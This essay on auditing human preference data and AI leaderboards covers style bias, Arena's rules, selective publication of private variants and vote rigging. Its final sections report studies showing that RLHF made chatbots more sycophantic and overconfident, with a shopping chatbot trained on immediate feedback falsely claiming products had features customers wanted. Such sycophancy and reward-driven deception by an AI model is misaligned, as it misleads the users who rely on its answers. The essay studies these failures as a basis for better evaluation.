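People like structured answers. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of the controlled pairs, and people preferred it about as often. In the reward models' training data, where the answers also differed in other ways, annotators chose the answer with a list over the one without 65.5% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting, and required a written justification. Voters on a public leaderboard get no such instructions, so these figures may overstate or understate how strongly those voters react to formatting.

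A preference for structure belongs in the score if the evaluation is meant to measure ease of use. If it is meant to measure accuracy, the auditor needs to know whether bullet points make people miss mistakes, which can't be inferred from a preference for lists. The auditor would have to put the same false sentence in a list and in a paragraph, then count how many people catch it in each.

Agreement with the user is harder to judge. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted examples from three preference datasets by whether the user's claims were valid, and found a larger share of valid claims in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The correlation between agreeing with the user and being preferred could therefore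 differ between these two datasets even if their annotators had identical tastes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the opinion in a question, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and they agreed with one another about as often as they would have by guessing. They may have been indifferent, or some may have liked the agreement while others found it irritating. Either way, this is evidence that people don't always reward flattery. But the rewrites were deliberately restrained and the questions were matters of opinion, so the test doesn't show what people do when a chatbot agrees with a false belief they hold themselves.

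### Finding confounds that nobody listed

A controlled test can check only properties the auditor has thought of. Other methods search preference data for patterns the auditor did not specify in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) generates written principles that explain a set of human choices. An auditor can read these principles for signs of bias.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more statistical method. It converts each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. For example, one feature might be strong when only one answer has emojis.

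The features start out as unlabelled numbers. To name each feature, Movva and colleagues give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong, and the model writes a short description. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its actual values closely enough.

They then estimate how each remaining feature relates to people's choices:

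$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. The $\ell$ term keeps the effect of length out of $\beta$ when a feature is more common in longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta$ into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

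They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In the Arena data, using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a 19-point higher win rate, and refusing a request with a 31-point lower one. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a 48-point lower win rate, although an estimated 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs.

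The effect of confidence varied by dataset. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a 14-point lower win rate in HH-RLHF, and definitive, unqualified answers had an 8-point higher win rate on Reddit. But in PRISM, where people often discussed subjects like abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions had an 8-point lower win rate. An auditor can't assume that a confound found in one dataset will have the same effect in another.

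The method also showed that answers emphasising sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate in Community Alignment, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Few people would have thought to test for this effect. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought the likely reason was that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. A reward model trained on these judgements could still learn that people dislike the subject.

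The features contain much of the information available for predicting choices, since they achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over random guessing. They also matched 60.4% of the explanations annotators wrote for their choices, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This match is modest support, because such explanations are unreliable.

Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause people's choices. Even after controlling for length, answers differ in many other ways, as the jargon example shows. They also doubt that embeddings capture whether an answer is correct, so the method could detect that B sounds confident but probably not that B is wrong about the pigment. Its results are best used to decide which controlled tests to run.

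Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found a trade-off between predicting choices and explaining them. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, they compared five methods on 27,734 pairs. The method of Movva and colleagues produced 32 features, 18 of which had descriptions that held up on new examples. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produced four such features. Methods trained on the choices predicted them much better but produced at most six such features. The study measured prediction on language models' choices, so the gap could differ for human votes.

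An auditor can run this kind of search before any training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test which concepts differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers, then let developers decide which ones a model should learn. Any such search needs a correction for the number of tests, since checking 32 irrelevant features at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.6 false discoveries.

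### Remedies when collecting judgements

An operator can adjust a ranking for style after the votes are in, but where possible it is better to keep style from affecting the votes, for example by controlling how the answers differ. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that these differed a lot in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in substance and were fairly consistent in style. Bullet points still had a large effect in that dataset, so the remaining differences in style can matter a great deal.

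Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected group of trained and motivated annotators, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* gives an example of how to select annotators. It had 15 people per language rate the certainty of 15 answers, kept the six whose ratings were most accurate, and then chose three of those based on how long they had taken. On a held-out test, human annotators matched the agreed label 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. However, these ratings tested whether people could recognise a confident tone, which is a different skill from judging an answer without being swayed by that tone.

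The lawyers' response to length suggests that expertise alone isn't enough. A more informative experiment would randomly assign some annotators to a short course on confident errors, then give everyone the same plain and assertive answers with planted mistakes. The course works if it narrows the gap between how often annotators catch mistakes in plain answers and how often they catch them in assertive ones. If it only makes them report more errors everywhere, they may have become more suspicious.

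Annotators may not use extra time for fact-checking. Yang and colleagues allowed lawyers up to 20 minutes for each evaluation, but the median comparison took 1.9 minutes. In the tone experiment, annotators were told to look facts up and were paid double for marking errors, but they reported factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive outputs. The experiment had no comparison group without the instructions and extra pay, so it cannot show whether these measures helped. Requiring annotators to link to a source for each verdict would at least show whether they had looked facts up.

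Asking a separate question about each property can show why an answer won. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by having the same pool of lawyers score documents against detailed checklists written by legal experts. The checklist scores favoured the better document 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for simple choices, and scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes per document. The two documents got the same score on about three quarters of the criteria.

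That supports overall preference, but the advantage may partly reflect length. If about 11 points of the choices' 16.9-point advantage over chance are associated with length, the remaining 6 points are close to the checklists' 4.2-point advantage. The comparison is rough because length may have influenced the checklist scores too. The checklists may also have omitted the qualities that Yang and colleagues varied.

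Separate questions can also change the overall judgement, which psychologists call priming. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, priming may have changed the ranking. People who hadn't seen the list of errors rated Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B (3.79 to 3.76). Those who had seen it rated MPT higher (3.77 to 3.66), and MPT had fewer errors of most types. The human-written references fell from third of five to last, so the finding that they came last depends on the primed scores.

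Priming is useful if an operator wants annotators to pay attention to particular errors, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to measure what people would choose without help.

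## Auditing a public leaderboard

A leaderboard operator can change how it counts votes after people have cast them, but not what the voters noticed. Arena is a good case for an outside audit because it is so influential and publishes its formulas, part of its data and a dated log of rule changes.

### Adjusting for style

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. To find out whether style was the reason, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

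$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is how much their answers differ in a style feature, and $\gamma$ is how much that feature affects votes. The software estimates $\gamma$ and the strengths together. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the estimate of $\gamma$ for length goes up.

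Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used length, headings, bold type and lists as features. They divided the difference in length by the total length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for more when the answers are short. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, and answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B and usually writes twice as much, which makes $z$ about 0.33. If $\gamma$ is 0.75, the extra length adds 0.25 to A's log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.155, which converts back to a win rate of about 54%. In rating points, A's lead falls from 70 to 27.

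The adjustment noticeably changed the real ranking. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

But a longer answer may win because it contains more useful detail. If that explained half of A's length advantage, the correct adjustment would be 0.125, and A's win rate should fall only to 57%. The regression can't separate the value of the detail from a preference for length itself, because $\gamma$ includes every reason longer answers win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and want to run randomised trials. Arena could start with formatting,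 by removing the headings and bold type from a random tenth of answers before voters see them. Length is harder to test, because shortening an answer usually removes content too.

Adjusting for an answer's position on the screen is much safer. In May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from chats that it had turned into comparisons, it found that voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term for this to the formula. Moving an answer to the left doesn't make it better, so the adjustment doesn't hide any difference in quality as long as Arena places answers at random. Arena also found that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat, and it adjusted for that as well. This adjustment is more debatable, since a model that continues a conversation smoothly may serve the user better.

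Arena has since extended style control to emoji and emotional tone, and again warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers. By late October 2026, the text leaderboard applied style control by default, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks. The search leaderboard has used the unadjusted formula by default since August 2025, because Arena noticed that style affected votes differently there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, also adjusts for loading time, which can influence voters even when the answer's text is the same.

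Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback, argues that Arena's voters choose long, heavily formatted answers with emoji over correct ones. Surge has a stake in that argument. Constantin reported that Arena's chief executive said Surge and Scale AI compete with Arena "for the same dollar".

Evidence from a different group of voters is more reassuring. The recruitment platform Prolific runs its own ranking of 51 models. When Prolific removed the estimated effects of length, flattery and unfounded confidence in *The State of HUMAINE*, the new ranking had a 0.99 correlation with the old one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. More verbose answers were slightly less likely to win. However, the language model that scored verbosity may have counted only padding, which voters could easily dislike even if they like long answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang instead counted every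 token.

### Adding accuracy to the score

Style control discounts features that might hide errors. The combined ranking that Arena launched in July 2026 instead counts the errors themselves, using its automated claim checks. Arena looks for the set of ratings that minimises

$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. $L_{\text{votes}}$ measures how badly the ratings predict people's votes, and $L_{\text{facts}}$ measures how badly they predict which answer was more accurate. The factuality weight, $w$, is 25% by default.

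The accuracy result for each comparison is a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t_A - t_B)/T}}$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the average truth probabilities of the claims in the two answers. In the earlier example, the correct answer about leaves averaged 0.95 and the longer answer with one false claim averaged 0.86. If $T$ were 0.1, A would get 0.71 of a win and B the other 0.29. A smaller $T$ would turn the same gap into a more decisive win. Arena sets $T$ so that the accuracy results vary as much as the votes do, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't measure how much a false claim matters.

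To see what the weight $w$ does, suppose there are only two models, A and B. Voters choose B 64% of the time, but B's average accuracy result against A is 0.40. If we ignore the small penalty, minimising the combined loss gives B a win rate of $0.64(1-w) + 0.40w$.

| Factuality weight | B's combined win rate | B's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 100 |
| 25% | 58% | 56 |
| 50% | 52% | 14 |
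| 75% | 46% | −28 |
| 100% | 40% | −70 |

A overtakes B when accuracy gets a weight of about 58%. More votes and better fact-checking would make the 64% and the 0.40 more precise, but which row of the table to use would still depend on how much accuracy someone would give up for an answer they like better. A person choosing a model for medical questions might want a weight of 75%, while someone who mostly writes birthday poems might want zero.

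Arena says that with the accuracy results weighted at 25%, neither an inaccurate model nor an accurate but unhelpful one can realistically reach first place. Other weights might also achieve this, and the choice affects which companies do well. As the weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Arena launched the combined ranking as an option that is off by default, so the standard ranking still gave the accuracy results no weight.

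If neither answer makes a checkable claim, Arena leaves the comparison out of the accuracy part and counts only the vote. If only one does, the other can't lose on accuracy, as in Arena's audit. A model that never made a checkable claim would get at least half a win in every comparison that counted toward accuracy, so the accuracy part alone would rate it average or better. By default, votes have three times the weight of the accuracy results, so voters can still penalize a model for avoiding checkable claims. If accuracy had 100% of the weight, the model would face no penalty for avoiding them.

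### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are volunteers who find the site themselves and type whatever they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Among 197,217 single-question conversations from late 2024 and early 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut an average of 20% of each month's prompts.

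Arena has since addressed some of this. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that limits how often the most repeated prompts count. The filter removes about 10% of votes. That November it added a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of all prompts. A company choosing a model for legal or medical work can use the rankings for those occupations instead of the general one.

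The mix of questions on Arena keeps changing. In 2026, Arena began turning some chats into comparisons, and these contain longer and harder questions and more programming than its ordinary comparisons. A model can therefore rise in the ranking because voters are asking different questions, even if neither the model nor voters' preferences have changed.

An operator who wants a more representative group of voters has to recruit them. For HUMAINE, the project behind Prolific's ranking, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes how they filled 22 demographic groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to annotators, so they had a commercial interest in finding that recruitment matters.

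Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities. Petrova and colleagues used census data to adjust the results for differences between the voters and the population. In the simplest version of this method, if people over 55 made up 35% of adults but only 10% of voters, each of their votes would count 3.5 times.

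Age affected the ranking most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement is probably due to chance. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and each demographic group supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons for 378 possible pairs of models. The smaller shifts for politics and ethnicity suggest that chance doesn't explain the whole age effect. An auditor could test this by splitting participants into random groups of the same sizes and measuring how far the ranks move.

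In its later report, Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged. Yet some models still ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Both findings can be true because models' ratings are so close that a difference too small to predict an individual's vote can move a model several places. If one group is two percentage points more likely to choose a model, a 50% win rate becomes 52%, which adds 14 rating points. On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, 15 points separated first place from third.

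The HUMAINE results also show how little an overall winner can reveal about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner without seeing a difference on these qualities. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary chats about sport or cooking may not have tested their safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety in scenarios designed to bring out differences.

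Ratings of several qualities aren't necessarily independent measurements, either. Prolific found that one underlying factor explained 65% of the variation across the five ratings. Participants seem to have formed a general impression and answered most of the questions to match it, much like the annotators who reported factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt.

### Which models count

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in 2025, audited how Arena treated the models it ranked, using combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they say they started the project after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors'.

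"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that companies could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names and publish only the result they liked. It identified 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

Companies also received very different amounts of data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees all the prompts voters send to that model. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

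To test how useful such data could be, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was fitting to Arena rather than improving in general, though chat data is unlikely to help much on a multiple-choice exam.

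The third complaint was that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 87.8% of open-weight ones, a fairly small difference.

Retiring models can distort the ranking of those that remain. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. With equal numbers of both, B would win 55%. If the operator retires D while voters mostly ask for the first kind of task, B's record against D stays close to 90%. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses indirect comparisons, that outdated record also affects models that never faced D. When D was retired halfway through the simulation, B and C ranked too high and A and D too low.

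Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for uneven vote counts across pairs of models, but a model that Arena retired last year has no votes on today's questions to reweight.

Arena replied to the paper in 2025 and disputed several of its claims.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Assessment |
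|---|---|---|
| Open models receive little of the data | Their share is 40.9%; the critics' 8.8% left out open-weight models | The figures count different things. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure |
| Large companies get special access to private tests | Any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine since January 2025 | Equal permission can still lead to very unequal use |
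| The testing policy was unstated | It had been public since March 2024 | Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, so the old wording was probably unclear on that point |
| Large companies' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the user experience | This explains the imbalance, but companies with leading models still get more data |
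| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used fixed prompts and an LLM judge, not people's votes | Arena is right that this doesn't measure a gain on its leaderboard. The 112% is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9% |

### How picking the best variant raises a score

The sharpest disagreement was about how much private testing inflates scores. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants. Randomness in the voting gives each a slightly different score, and the company publishes the highest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in one score). With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten would be about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20.

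*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from its simulations, but its figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena objected that these numbers depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. The figures support this objection, since a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while 50 points from 20 implies only 27.

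Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible. If each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Ties would make these errors a little smaller.

The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the result was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since the gap was 17 points and the standard error of the difference was about 15. But a company benefits from this noise if it can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one.

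Variants usually differ in quality, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also points out that AI companies test many versions privately anyway, so testing them on its site gives the public a say in which ones are released. If true quality varies among the ten variants with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is also 10, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 14. The winner will look about 22 points better than the average variant. About 11 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and the other 11 are luck.

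New votes can remove the lucky gain from a model's score, as Arena says, but only gradually if Arena pools them with the old votes. If a model received 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after, half of the gain would remain.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Arena's best-known controversy began in April 2025, when Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. The version people could download was different. Surge AI claims that when someone asked the customised model what time it was, it replied with bold type, emoji and a list of options instead of a simple answer.

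In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and said it would update its policies.

The ranking was misleading because readers assumed it described the model they could download, when voters had judged a customised version. More votes would not have fixed this, because people did prefer the customised version's answers, and new voters with similar tastes would have kept its score high. If Meta had released that version to everyone, the score would have accurately measured how much voters liked it, though not how often it was right.

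### How few votes can change the top ranks

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the top of a ranking depends on individual votes in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. They searched for the most influential votes, removed them, and recalculated the ratings. Removing 0.003% of votes, equivalent to one or two out of 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues chose to remove the votes that most affected the ranking. Removing the same number at random would almost never change the result. The finding is best read as evidence that the top two models were practically tied. The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller evaluation with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, was more robust.

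Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports simulations, based on 1.7 million past votes, in which hundreds of dishonest new votes were enough to raise a model's rank. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also excludes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity.

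An auditor should treat models whose confidence intervals overlap as possibly tied, regardless of their listed order. Grouping models with similar scores into tiers, as Prolific already does, would show the results more accurately than a numbered list.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

In late October 2026, Arena's rules included some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but not the two that would most directly limit selective publication.

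| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares the results of private tests only with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists or several developers offer cheaper and better ones |
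| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena records them in a public list |

The rules for labeling scores have become stricter. In 2025, LMArena gave a model's score a special label only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena now labels a score "preliminary" whenever it tested the model anonymously before release, and keeps the label until the model has enough new votes. The rules don't include a threshold, although Arena's 2025 plan had set it at 2,000 votes. They also don't require Arena to discard the earlier votes.

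Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and the public must have access to the model for at least 30 days after launch. A developer can get a model listed shortly before release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and releases it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. These rules address what went wrong with Maverick, but a company can still tune its public model to win votes.

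Up to 80% of Arena's comparisons could also involve an unreleased model. At least one model in every comparison must be public, but only 20% of comparisons have to be between two public models. Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the developers.

Arena's rules on how often models appear have become less specific. In April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The October version mentions only adjustments for integrity and user experience, so it is harder for outsiders to check whether Arena is following its policy.

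### Arena's conflicts of interest

Some of Arena's paying customers make the models it ranks, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch highlights in its headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Sacra's investor note, *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, says that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests. It warns that even the appearance of bias could damage trust in the ranking, the company's main asset.

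This conflict matters even if no customer buys a higher rank, because Arena decides how many variants a developer may test, which adjustments the default ranking includes, and how much weight to give false claims. Each decision helps some companies and hurts others. For example, if Arena had made the combined ranking its default in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have gained and Anthropic would probably have lost.

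Arena released its ranking software in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. With the software and the published votes, an outsider can recalculate ratings, remove the style terms or try a different weight for ties. But Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes, and an outsider can't use software to find out how many private variants a company tested before choosing one.

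Arena could fix that without publishing the private scores. For each listed model, it could report how many variants the developer tested and how many votes each variant received. An auditor could then estimate the largest gain likely to come from luck, and readers could see whether a model's lead was bigger than that.

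## Testing preference as a training objective

Annotators' slight preference for confident wording may do little harm in a leaderboard, which ranks answers that models have already written. It may do much more harm in training, which changes the answers a model will write next.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward model has learned from annotators' choices to score each answer as

$$r = q + b\,a$$

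where $q$ is the answer's quality, $a$ is its assertiveness and $b$ is the undeserved reward for each unit of assertiveness. On a leaderboard, a bias of $b = 0.3$ makes no difference between two equally assertive models. If one is a unit more assertive than the other, it gains 0.3, which matters only when the two are close in quality.

In training, $\beta$ again sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of writing each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

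Now suppose that quality and assertiveness each follow a bell curve across the answers the starting model might write. Suppose also that they are independent, so confident answers are no better on average than hedged ones. Because $e^{r/\beta} = e^{q/\beta} \times e^{ba/\beta}$, training reweights the two curves separately. Multiplying a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ by $e^{tx}$ keeps its shape and moves its average up by $t\sigma^2$. Here $t$ is $1/\beta$ for quality and $b/\beta$ for assertiveness, which gives

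$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta a = \frac{b\,\sigma_a^2}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta q} = b\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_q^2}$$

If $b$ is 0.3 and assertiveness has four times the variance of quality, assertiveness rises by 1.2 units for every unit of quality. The reward then rises by 1.36 (1 + 0.3 × 1.2), so a developer who measures progress with the same kind of vote will overstate the gain in quality by 36%.

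The price $\beta$ has dropped out of the ratio. A stricter penalty slows both changes equally and doesn't make the mixture any healthier.

The variances matter because training favours some of the answers the starting model might write over others. A model can vary its tone on any question, but on many questions it either knows the facts or doesn't, so its answers vary less in quality. If the variance of assertiveness were twenty times that of quality, training would raise assertiveness by six units for every unit it raised quality.

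If confident answers tend to be better, training on quality alone will also make the model more assertive, so a more assertive model isn't proof of biased annotators. With the same variances and a correlation of 0.5, assertiveness rises by one unit per unit of quality even when $b$ is zero.

### Reward overoptimisation

In the bell-curve model, quality always improves, but by less than the reward indicates. In real training, the reward can keep rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls, which is called reward overoptimisation.

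*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a result that explains how this can happen. When a prompt states a false belief, training makes the model agree more often if the average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. That average can depend almost entirely on a few answers with extremely high rewards.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Agreeing answers earn 0, except for one in a hundred that is so charming that it earns 5. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.05, so the reward model appears to favor corrections. With $\beta$ at 2, training cuts the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 40%. But with $\beta$ at 0.5, it multiplies the probability of each correction by about 7 and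 that of each charming answer by about 22,000, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The share of agreeing answers rises to 97%. A developer who tested only $\beta = 2$ would have concluded that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

Wu looked for this kind of failure with reward models trained on partly reversed labels. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, either from the first few or from all 64. Another reward model, trained on the original labels, then scored the selected answers, so no people took part in this test. When half the labels were reversed, using the resulting reward model to select from 64 answers was no better than selecting at random.

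Yet the faulty reward model's scores rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. They had to, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first four, whatever the scores measure. A rising reward therefore shows that the selection is working, but not whether the answers are getting better. The faulty model's scores weren't entirely random, since their correlation with length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

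### Training for immediate satisfaction

The best controlled evidence comes from *RLHS*, the study in which people rated a shopping chatbot before and after learning what they had bought. The researchers had trained two versions of the chatbot from Llama-3-8B, using a larger language model to play the customers and supply all the training feedback. The larger model gave feedback on one version straight after the conversation and on the other after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

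The researchers then randomly assigned 200 real people to the two versions. They scored each decision −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for finding the cheapest suitable one.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
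| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary preference score would have called the two versions equal. With the first, people would on average have done better to buy nothing.

The comparison isolates the effect of feedback timing unusually well, but the setting was close to a worst case. Customers couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on a chatbot that could. The 200 participants also saw prewritten replies in only ten scenarios, so the results are less certain than the sample size suggests. The damage hardly extended beyond the shopping task. The rate of sycophancy on a general test rose from 68.5% in the original model to 70% after training on immediate feedback.

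*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, examined the same trained models more closely. The researchers controlled what the chatbot could see about a feature the customer wanted, and an LLM judge recorded what the chatbot then claimed. When the product lacked the feature, the chatbot claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the product table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

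If the feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unknown, a "yes" from the chatbot was true 73% of the time before training and 39% after, barely better than the 33% a customer could assume without asking. Liang and colleagues also used direct multiple-choice questions to estimate what the models had inferred from the table. The estimates suggest that training changed what the chatbot claimed more than what it inferred.

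They also counted subtler faults, including paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping task, but all four faults they tracked rose by only 8 to 10 points on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. These counts are weaker evidence than the results on false claims about features, because people who applied the same categories barely agreed with one another (their chance-corrected agreement was 0.03 to 0.18), although the LLM judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. Paltering still deserves attention because each statement in it is true, so an audit that checks claims one at a time will miss it.

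### Agreement with the user

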